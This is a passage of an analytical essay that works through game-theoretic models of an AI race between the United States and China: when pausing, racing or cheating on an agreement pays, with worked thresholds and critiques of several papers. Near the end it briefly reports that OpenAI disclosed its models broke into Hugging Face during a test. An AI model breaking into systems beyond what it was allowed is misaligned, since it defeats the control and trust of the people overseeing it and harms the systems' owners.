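Katja Grace, whom Papenhausen credits with making the point before him, described this gap in Time in 2023. She wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and money. She also explained why the arms race comparison fails. In an ordinary arms race, one side could in theory get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice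 with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might also sprint.

In her later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responds to the objection that companies and governments plainly are racing. She argues that this shows how they behave, not what is good for them. She compares them to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications assume that racing is in each competitor's interest, which in Papenhausen's formula means that p is below W / (W + D).

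### How sure each side must be of the other

Papenhausen claims only that an agreement above his threshold is feasible in game-theoretic terms, and makes no claim about the politics. He says the hard part is verification and assurance. One can also use his model to calculate how much assurance each side needs, although the essay does not do this.

Let t be the probability that the rival keeps the pause. With Papenhausen's payoffs, pausing is the better choice when t is greater than

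(1 − p)·W / (p·D).

With D nine times W and a risk of exactly 10%, this comes to 1, so a state should pause only if it is certain of its rival. At 15% it needs to be 63% sure, at 20% it needs 44%, and at 30% it needs 26%. If the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, the break-even risk is about 18% instead of 10%. (The earlier formula gave 21% for even odds and similar values because it assumed that a racing state always wins and held the rival's risk at 15%.)

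When W and D are equal and the rival is equally likely to cheat or comply, the break-even risk is 67%, which fits "well north of 50%". Ash did not derive his number this way, but by this calculation, someone who shares it has to believe that a catastrophe is no worse than a victory is good, and that the rival is at least as likely to break a promise as to keep it.

The badness of losing matters again here. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, a state facing a 20% risk needs to be 71% sure that its rival would also stop, instead of 44%. So Ash's fear does affect whether a pause is possible. It raises the standard of verification that a state should demand, but it doesn't change W / (W + D).

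Both governments must also see the risk similarly. If Washington puts it at 20% and Beijing at 5%, with D nine times W for each, Washington is in a stag hunt but Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma and will cheat if it can. Papenhausen has some evidence for the American side. Besides the figures from Amodei and Musk, he cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called the risk "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has called it "probably non-negligible". For China he has only a mention of loss of control in a recent speech by Xi Jinping, which he admits he does not know how to interpret.

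### A race that nobody calls off

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, studied a more modest agreement in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses only whether to develop at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. Cooperation means that both build carefully.

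The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still gets there first with probability x, which is less than a half. Finally, if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger, which includes misuse and war as well as loss of control. The expected payoffs are

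| | The other country is careful | The other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **This country is careful** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **This country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the other country is careful. Accelerating raises this country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and costs it c. An agreement to be careful is therefore stable when

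(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

If the left side is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the report's title. Otherwise it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here works like a stag hunt.

The paper gives no numbers, so the values here are illustrative. Let being first be worth A = 1 and being second B = 0.5. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of being first if both are careful, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 75%. The temptation to cheat is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If a catastrophe is a loss of 2 and acceleration causes one with probability p, the expected loss is c = 2p, and the break-even risk is 0.125 / 2, or about 6%. At a 5% risk, accelerating alone gives 0.775 and mutual care gives 0.75, so a country would cheat. At 10%, accelerating alone gives only 0.675, so it would not.

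This 6% is the risk that acceleration adds, because the model assigns no loss to careful development. niplav's inputs are a 10% risk for a racing United States and a 2% risk for an unhurried joint project. This eight-point difference would be enough to keep the careful agreement stable in the example. Second place in the example is worth about 0.76 on the common scale. Someone who values the rival's safe victory that highly and is sure the rival would build with a 15% risk has a break-even risk of 35% for ceding, but should want both sides to slow down once acceleration adds more than 6%.

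Unlike in Papenhausen's model, the threshold depends on how bad losing is. Nobody can call off this race, so a careful country has a 50% chance of coming second even if the rival keeps its word. The worse second place is, the more tempting it is to cheat. If second place is worth nothing, the break-even risk in the example doubles to 12.5%. If second place is as bad as first place is good (B = −1, which Abraham and colleagues exclude by requiring B to be positive), the break-even risk is 25%. Ash's fear of losing is therefore a better argument against an agreement to build carefully than against an agreement not to build.

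Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round, since governments revise their plans as the technology develops. Each round has a fixed chance that AGI arrives and the game ends. Until then, each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress, and these returns may depend on its speed. Suppose the chance is 10%, so that nine rounds pass without AGI on average, and a country accelerating alone earns an extra 0.01 in each of them. If each country chooses a speed once and keeps to it, cheating earns an extra 0.09 before AGI arrives, in addition to the 0.125, which raises the break-even risk from 6% to about 11%. Small commercial gains from going fast can therefore nearly double the risk needed to keep an agreement stable, if they last long enough.

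The break-even risk changes if each country can see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries are careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A cheater then gets only one round's head start before a permanent race with all its risk. If mutual acceleration earns the same ordinary returns as mutual care, the break-even risk falls to about 1%. This figure assumes that countries detect cheating within a round, and Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment cannot work if they cannot detect it.

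*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND model of the United States and China, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated rounds makes the competition worse, as does adding new superweapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time. In both RAND models, the prospects for an agreement depend on governments believing that the danger is large.

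### When cheating pays

A state that breaks an agreement might still lose the race. Papenhausen leaves this out, because in his model a state that builds alone always wins. This possibility is central to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which studies a tamper-resistant processor inside AI chips that could prove to outsiders what the chips had been computing. If such a device exposed a secret project quickly, the other side could start racing before falling far behind.

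They set the value of the agreement at 1 and of winning the race at 1.5. Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let w be the probability that the first side to break the agreement goes on to win. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.5 × (1 − p) × w, and the agreement holds if this is less than 1. With a 10% risk, it holds when w is less than 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%, the figure in their paper. The first side to cheat would therefore need odds of about three to one to gain by it.

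To find the break-even risk, solve the same condition for p instead:

p* = 1 − 1 / (1.5·w).

| Chance that the first to cheat wins | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 67% or less | 0% |
| 74% | 10% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% | 33% |

In the first row, the agreement holds even if the technology is perfectly safe, because the cheater risks too much by starting a race that it could lose. The last row is Papenhausen's case of a certain winner, and his formula gives the same result. Victory is worth 0.5 more than the agreement and catastrophe is worth 1 less, so the threshold is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. Aarne and Petrie also state that no head start would make cheating worthwhile if the risk p is above 1/1.5, or 67%. This seems to be a mistake, since their own condition gives 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

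They valued winning at 1.5 times a state's present share, as a compromise. If states value territory and resources in proportion to their size, winning everything might be worth between 2 and 10 times their present share. If they care mostly about keeping what they have, it would be worth barely more than 1. They based the risk partly on a 2023 survey in which the median of 2,778 machine learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They doubled this to 10% because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the future the researchers had in mind, and because it could also lead to a great-power war. The threshold depends less on the risk than on the value of winning. Halving the risk to 5% lowers the chance of winning that the first to cheat needs from 74% to 70%, while raising the value of winning to 2 lowers it to 56%.

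Treating defeat as no better than extinction makes the agreement look too stable, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If losing to the rival is worth 0.5, half as much as the agreement, the first state to cheat needs only a 61% chance of winning to gain from it. So a state that dreads its rival's victory is less likely to break this agreement, because breaking it starts a race that the state could lose. In the RAND model, the same dread makes a state more likely to cheat, because the race is already under way.

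Stricter control does not necessarily make an agreement safer. Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report violations with chips that block forbidden work. If the chips only report violations, every country can respond at once, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. But the resulting race would be sudden and dangerous because every country would already have the chips. If the chips block forbidden work, a country that gets around the block can go ahead while its rivals' chips are still restricted. Its chance of winning could then be far above 74%.

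Getting a leading country to sign is also harder than Aarne and Petrie's summary suggests. With their central numbers, a country with an 80% chance of winning the race would do better to keep racing, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and the agreement is worth 1. They write that joining could still make sense for such a country, but it would need to put the misalignment risk above 17%, or its rival would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08. A country with a long lead could also spend some of it on safety, which lowers the risk and makes cheating attractive again. Aarne and Petrie accept that leaving this out overstates the stability of weak agreements.

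### Stopping alone

In all of the models, a state that stops or slows down alone does worse than it would by racing, so none of these results means that a state should stop if its rival goes on. The table gives the payoffs at a 20% risk for Papenhausen's model with D = 9, and at a 10% risk for the others. Each row has its own scale, so payoffs can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Both keep the agreement | Both race | Only the rival races |
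|---|---|---|---|
| Papenhausen | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| Aarne and Petrie | 1 | 0.675 | 0 |

This ordering depends partly on Papenhausen's assumption that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. In a reply to a commenter, he noted that if the loser's system can also cause one, pausing may be the better choice whatever the rival does. For instance, two independent projects that each carry a 20% risk together carry a 36% risk. With D = 9, racing against a racing rival is then worth −3.24, worse than the −2.6 from staying out.

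The RAND model has a similar weak point. Abraham and colleagues apply the cost c to both countries whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country wins with a safer system. If the cost arises only when a hasty country wins, the threshold for keeping the agreement in the example rises slightly, from 6% to 8%. But once haste adds more than 25% risk, a country does better to stay careful even while its rival accelerates, because a careful country that wins prevents the catastrophe.

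None of the three models includes the possibility that one side stops first and the other follows its example, though a 2026 model of a moratorium does. Without that possibility, someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a victory is good should keep building until there is a verified agreement to stop, and then sign it.

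## A model of when a state gains by pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Edward Roussel of KU Leuven's Institute of Philosophy and six co-authors argue that a state can serve its own interest by pausing, in some conditions even while its rival races. Two of the seven are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their equations are in an appendix, so readers can check the result.

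### Safety, speed and enmity

The model is adapted from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. In that paper, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

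A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster. These payoffs are the same as those on the common scale, with v = 1 − e.

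Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ in capability, both teams know it, and the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Letting the leader win is worth at least as much when s is at most Δ/e, so the second team doesn't try to overtake. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

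With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can set its safety at 0.5 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A team that hates its rival will take large risks to overtake it, which forces the leader to take large risks too.

This is the main result of the 2013 model. Adding teams also raises the risk in most cases, and so does giving teams more information about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1, where capability varies twice as much as safety can, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety.

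People can also change the level of enmity. Bova and colleagues consider firms that promise to give away part of their winnings. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity halves, and a leader can choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum.

### What the 2026 model changes

Roussel and colleagues keep the tradeoff between safety and speed but let a state choose only between two policies, racing and pausing. A state that races accepts a 15% risk that its system will cause a catastrophe if it arrives first. A state that pauses accepts no such risk but moves more slowly. Four variables describe the situation.

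- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leading state is ahead. At parity it is 0.
- The winner's advantage, W, lies between 0 and 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. (This is not the W of Papenhausen's formula, which stood for the gain from winning.)
- The cost of a catastrophe, C, is a loss that both states suffer whoever causes it. It can be larger than 1, so that a catastrophe is worse than a victory is good.
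- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck there is in the race. When it is close to 0, the state that is ahead almost always wins.

In the equations, pausing means choosing maximum safety, and a state that pauses may still build the system first. If both states pause at parity, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's system is certain to be safe. A mutual pause in this model is therefore closer to the agreement to build carefully in the RAND model than to a world in which nobody builds.

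Racing multiplies a state's odds of arriving first by a factor k, which depends on the risk p that it accepts:

k = exp(p/σ).

With a 15% risk and an uncertainty of 0.1, k is about 4.5. Two equal rivals start with odds of one to one. If only one races, its odds become 4.5 to one, so it has an 82% chance of arriving first and the other has 18%. If both race, the two factors cancel and each has a 50% chance.

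### The two thresholds

Let L be the leading state's chance of losing when both states follow the same policy. Written with p for the risk of racing, the appendix gives two conditions. If the rival pauses, the leading state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ W·L·(1 − 1/k)/p − 1.

If the rival races, the leading state does best to pause anyway when

C ≥ W·L·(1 − p)·(k − 1)/p − 1.

At parity, L is 0.5. With W = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state gains by pausing alone only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

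When both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory. A state that breaks the pause raises its own chance to 0.82 × 0.85, or 69.5%, but creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Its chance of safe victory rises by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3, a ratio of about 1.6.

When both states race, each has a 42.5% chance of a safe victory, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one state pauses while the other keeps racing, its own chance of a safe victory falls to 18.2%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3%. Pausing therefore lowers its chance of a safe victory by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.7, a ratio of 8.9 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

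In this model, a state that pauses alone can gain only because it may still win the race safely. If pausing left it no chance of winning, its rival would win with a system just as dangerous as the state's own would have been, and the state values a rival's victory less than its own. Racing would then be better at any level of risk.

If the loser keeps something (W = 0.7), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. But on the common scale, the rival's safe victory is worth

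v = 1 − W/(1 + C),

and this comes to 0.61 at both of the lower thresholds and 0.90 at both of the higher ones. The two examples give the same answer in different units. At parity, a mutual pause is stable for a state with v above 0.61, and pausing alone pays for a state with v above 0.90.

W and C together therefore replace the older model's enmity, which equals W/(1 + C). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe was already worse than a defeat whenever enmity was below 1, although Roussel and colleagues present this as new in theirs. The larger changes are that luck helps decide who wins and that a state chooses between only two policies.

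### Four possible situations

Each state has both thresholds, and the trailing state's are higher because it has more to gain from a risky sprint. We can compare the four thresholds to find which combinations of policies are stable. Roussel and colleagues name four cases.

In "Preemption" both states race, either because each would race regardless of what the other did, or because one would and the other then has to race too. In "Trust" mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In "Subversion" the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. In "Safe Harmony" both pause.

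The table applies their formulas to three sizes of lead, with W = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Each cell gives the range of C for which the situation arises.

| Leading state's chance if both follow the same policy | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

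A mutual race can persist up to a C of 8.9 when the states are evenly matched, compared with 4.3 or 1.4 when one state is ahead. In this sense, Roussel and colleagues are right that the temptation to race is strongest at parity. But racing is the only stable outcome over a wider range when the leading state has a 73% chance than at parity, because the trailing state is then harder to satisfy.

The second row also includes a case in which one state pauses and the other follows. If C is 5, the leading state pauses whatever its rival does. The trailing state would race if the leader raced, because its threshold for pausing alone is 13.4, but once the leader pauses, it does better to pause too.

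At parity, a state that paused first, in public and in a way it could not quickly reverse, would similarly give its rival a reason to pause whenever C is above 1.6. Setting an example would then work if a catastrophe were more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 8.9 times. The model does not include this move because both states choose at the same time. The payoffs give the rival this reason to pause only if it can see the first state's pause and believes it will last.

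### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues call the 15% risk "empirically grounded" and explain it in a footnote. They write that the median researcher puts the risk of human extinction at around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters of this size. They also cite an older survey that found a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They chose 15% as an estimate between these figures.

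The 38% and the 51% are shares of people, so they cannot be averaged with probabilities. They come from the 2023 survey that Aarne and Petrie also used, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). One question asked how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run if machines outperformed people at every task. Respondents gave "extremely bad" a 9% probability on average, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%. Three other questions asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 41% to 51% of respondents gave those outcomes at least 10%.

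The 31% does come from probabilities, but it includes outcomes that most people would not call a catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. On average, respondents gave 13% to an outcome that was "on balance bad" and 18% to one that was "extremely bad", which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe. The average for "extremely bad" ranged from 6% among members of a Greek AI association to 24% among people who had attended AGI conferences. The question was about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence.

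None of these surveys asked how much more dangerous a racing state is than a careful one, which is the estimate needed for the model. Respondents were thinking of AI development as a whole, including any danger that remains when people are careful. In the model, a state that pauses has no risk. If a careful project carried a 5% risk and everything else stayed the same, the thresholds at parity would rise from 1.6 to 2.7 and from 8.9 to 13.8.

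### When a higher risk favours racing

A higher risk makes a mutual pause more attractive, but in these equations it makes pausing alone harder to justify, because a state that accepts more risk also moves faster. A state that accepts a 30% risk has cut twice as many corners as one that accepts 15%, and its odds of arriving first go up by a factor of 20 instead of 4.5. A state that pauses against a rival accepting a 30% risk has less than a 5% chance of winning.

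The table gives the thresholds for C at parity with W = 1. In the last column, the speed gained by racing is fixed at its value for a 15% risk.

| Risk of racing | Mutual pause is stable | Pausing alone pays | Pausing alone pays, with the speed gain held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 | 3.1 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions, and both can be right. The equations of Roussel and colleagues describe rivals who take more risk to go faster. But someone who raises their risk estimate from 15% to 30% after reading a worrying experiment has learned that the same system, built at the same speed, is more dangerous than they thought. The last column applies to that person, and the higher risk is a reason to pause.

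If the speed gain is held constant, one can also calculate a break-even risk, which the paper does not do. At parity and with k = 4.5, a mutual pause is stable if p is at least 0.39·(1 − v). A state gains by pausing alone if p/(1 − p) is at least 1.74·(1 − v).

| Value of the rival's safe victory (v) | Break-even risk if the rival pauses | Break-even risk if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 15% |
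| 0.8 | 8% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 58% |
| 0 | 39% | 64% |

At v = 0.8, the basic formula gave a break-even risk of 32% for ceding to a rival with a 15% risk, and 10% for a mutual pause with n = 0.9. This model's figures are similar, but the two differ much more for a state that dreads the rival. Under the basic formula, a state with v = 0 should never cede, but in this model it should pause alone once the risk passes 64%. At that risk, racing gives it a 50% × 36% = 18% chance of a safe victory, the same as pausing.

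### How much depends on luck

That 18% is the weakest number in the model because it follows from an uncertainty of 0.1, for which Roussel and colleagues offer no evidence. They also try 0.2, which at parity reduces the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2, while an uncertainty of 0.05 raises it to 53. Nobody knows how many extra points of risk it takes to overtake a careful rival, and doubling or halving the uncertainty can make pausing alone plausible or absurd.

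Roussel and colleagues also misleadingly describe the variable as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In their equations one of the two states always wins, so the variable represents luck in who gets there first. A chance that superintelligence is impossible, or decades away, would affect the comparison differently, because a state that races without building it neither wins nor causes a catastrophe.

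The game is also played only once, so a state cannot change its decision after seeing what its rival does. In the RAND model, being able to respond makes an agreement much easier to keep. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause for as long as extra safety work was worth more than getting ahead, and then sprint.

They list other extensions that could change the results. A third policy, in which a state keeps building but spends more on safety, might be best in a narrow set of conditions. The loser of the race might also still build its own system, which would add the second risk that Papenhausen mentioned.

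### Is perceived risk rising?

States act on what they believe, so Roussel and colleagues ask whether the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They say that it is, and that the conditions for a moratorium "may be closer than is commonly assumed". They cite the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later in which hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading companies ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They add 2023 polls in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat worried about extinction and 61% of Americans saw a risk to humanity. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024.

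This shows that many people were worried in 2023. Showing that worry was rising would require answers to the same question at two different times, and the only repeated survey among their sources, by Grace and colleagues, found a decline. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Governments did not move steadily in one direction either. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the White House titled that year's AI plan *Winning the Race*.

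Newer evidence supports the claim better, at least for researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the next round of the same survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The average rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3%. The summer of 2026 may have mattered more. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the pessimists seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by September the safety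 researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The players in the model are governments, however, and there is less evidence about them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an NPR report from the same month with the headline "Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown". American voters may favor a slowdown more than their president does. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a poll in which 65% wanted American companies to pace their development even if China did not agree to do the same. That is a mild version of the policy with the higher of the two thresholds.

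Most of this evidence is about how likely people think a catastrophe is, while C measures how bad it would be. Few people need convincing that extinction would be terrible. If governments come to think extinction is more likely, that raises p, which Roussel and colleagues hold at 15%. A mutual pause then becomes easier to sustain. Whether a unilateral pause does too depends on whether the extra risk comes from the technology or from a rival cutting corners to go faster.

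## The argument that the size of the risk does not matter

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state pauses alone if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. Some people deny that any such threshold exists once the rival is certain to build. A 2024 forum exchange under *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* makes their argument informally. One participant wrote that if China is working on a technology that will end humanity, the United States has no reason to work on it too. Another answered that this holds only if the end is certain. Someone objected that a 95% risk was surely enough, and the reply was that if AI destroys humanity, it hardly matters which country built it, but that in the remaining 5% of cases it matters a great deal, because the country that gets there first will probably dominate the world.

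The basic formula supports this reasoning when the rival is certain to build (b = 1) and both sides run the same risk (p = r). Racing is then worth 1 − p and ceding is worth v·(1 − p), so racing is better at any risk below 100% if v is below 1. For someone with v = 0.2, racing is worth 0.05 and ceding 0.01 at a 95% risk, and the values are 0.95 and 0.19 at a 5% risk. Racing is five times as good in both cases. Racing is still better even if the state might lose, because any chance of getting there first is better than none.

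If the two risks differ, racing is better when

(1 − p) / (1 − r) > v.

At v = 0.8, a state whose rival would run a 15% risk should race only if its own risk is below 32%, the threshold found earlier, which is a margin of 17 percentage points. If the rival would run a 95% risk, the threshold is 96%, a margin of one point. So the more dangerous the technology, the less extra risk it takes to make racing the worse choice.

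### Why investors wait

David Tan, a finance researcher at the American University of the Middle East in Kuwait and Macquarie University in Sydney, put the argument in mathematical form. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) starts from a puzzle about investment.

Economists call an opportunity to invest a real option because, like a financial option, it gives the right but not the obligation to pay a fixed cost for something of uncertain value. Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and will turn out next year to be worth either 150 or 50, with even odds. Building now gains nothing on average. A company that waits a year will build only if the mine is worth 150, so it has an even chance of gaining 50, or 25 on average. The more uncertain the value, the more a company gains by waiting.

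A rival can destroy this gain. If two companies want the same mine, each has a reason to build just before the other, so both keep moving their plans earlier. They stop only when being first is no better than being second. Game theorists call this a preemption game. But rivals sometimes wait anyway. Tan cites a 2002 model by Helen Weeds in which both hold back, like marathon runners who pace each other and put off the sprint.

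AGI is about as uncertain as an investment can be, so the theory predicts that investors will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan attributes this mismatch to the earlier models' assumption that an investor can lose only the money it spends. A misaligned AGI would harm the investor's rival as much as the investor, so the rival would not protect itself by waiting.

### The leader and the follower

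In the model, the first of two states to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. A safe system is worth a prize, of which the follower gets a share S. The leader pays an investment cost I. With probability p the system is misaligned, and each state suffers a loss D. (Tan writes the formulas with the probability of success, 1 − p.) The expected payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)·(1 − p)·prize − p·D − I,

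follower = S·(1 − p)·prize − p·D.

Tan expects S to be close to 0 because AGI would let the leader dominate in every field. The term p·D is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a state subtracts one from the other to see whether it should go first:

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)·(1 − p)·prize − I.

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Setting the difference to 0 gives the smallest prize for which a state would rush to deploy, the preemption threshold:

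I / ((1 − 2S)·(1 − p)).

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Tan's. Suppose the investment costs 1, the prize is worth 10 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 90, with a 20% risk of catastrophe and no prize for the follower. Leading is worth 8 − 18 − 1 = −11, and following is worth −18. The state deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if the rival deploys. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 900 instead, leading is worth −173 and following is worth −180, so leading is still better by 7.

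### The suicide region

If nobody built anything, both states would get 0. A state that could count on this would deploy only if leading were worth more than 0, which requires a prize of at least

(I + p·D) / ((1 − S)·(1 − p)).

Tan calls this the survival threshold. In the suicide region, which lies between the two thresholds, a state deploys the system out of fear of its rival, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had built it.

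The revised paper adds a third threshold, for a benevolent planner who decides for both states. The planner counts D twice because both states would suffer it, and so needs a prize of at least (I + 2p·D) / (1 − p). The table gives the three thresholds at a 20% risk, with I = 1 and S = 0.

| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
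| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 90 | 1.25 | 23.75 | 46.25 |
| 900 | 1.25 | 226.25 | 451.25 |

As D increases, the preemption threshold stays the same and the survival threshold rises, so the region between them widens. In this model, a worse catastrophe does not deter either state and only adds to the cases in which they race against their own interest. The planner's threshold is still too low for humanity as a whole, because it counts only the two countries in the race.

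Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a first strike survives, so D does not cancel, and a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he writes that in the AGI race mutual destruction is "no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition". Papenhausen's *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes the opposite, that fear of its own system can deter a builder as retaliation deters an attacker. In Papenhausen's model, nobody builds when a state holds back, while in Tan's the rival does. Without the investment cost, Tan's nuclear formula gives Papenhausen's threshold, W / (W + D).

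The cancellation also removes only D. The probability p stays in the formula, because a state has to pay I for a chance at the prize, and a higher risk makes that chance smaller. So Tan's model has a break-even risk after all:

p* = 1 − I / ((1 − 2S)·prize).

In the example, the break-even risk is 90%. If the prize is worth 100 times the investment, it is 99%. The 95% risk from the forum exchange would stop a state in the first case but not in the second.

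### Two remedies

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work because they would not change the payoffs. One of his remedies is a cost that only the leader bears, so it cannot cancel out. Before deploying a system, a state would deposit money with an independent custodian, and would lose it if the system were deployed without a safety certificate. The state would have to deposit the money in advance because nobody would be left to collect a penalty after a catastrophe.

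According to the revision, a private liability of 2D raises the preemption threshold to the planner's level. Half of this liability makes the leader count its own loss, and the other half makes it count the rival's. The December draft used a formula under which a leader would need no liability when the follower gets nothing. That cannot be right, because the pressure to be first is strongest in that case.

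Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers the rule most useful for disasters that people would survive. But the deposit he describes could be much smaller. Under his formula, the leader pays only if the system is misaligned, whereas a leader without a certificate would lose the deposit either way. A certain loss of 2p·D has the same effect as a 2D penalty that applies only with probability p, so the deposit in the example could be 36 instead of 180. Even a deposit slightly above 7 would prevent deployment in the example, because being first is worth only 7 more than being second.

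Setting the amount is probably easier than finding someone who could hold a deposit from the American and Chinese governments and keep it. Tan also admits that a state might forfeit the money in exchange for total dominance.

His other remedy is to share the prize through a windfall clause, here a treaty that redistributes the gains from AGI. If the follower's share were half, the leader would get nothing extra for its investment and nobody would want to go first. The share needed to reach the planner's threshold is

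p·D / (I + 2p·D),

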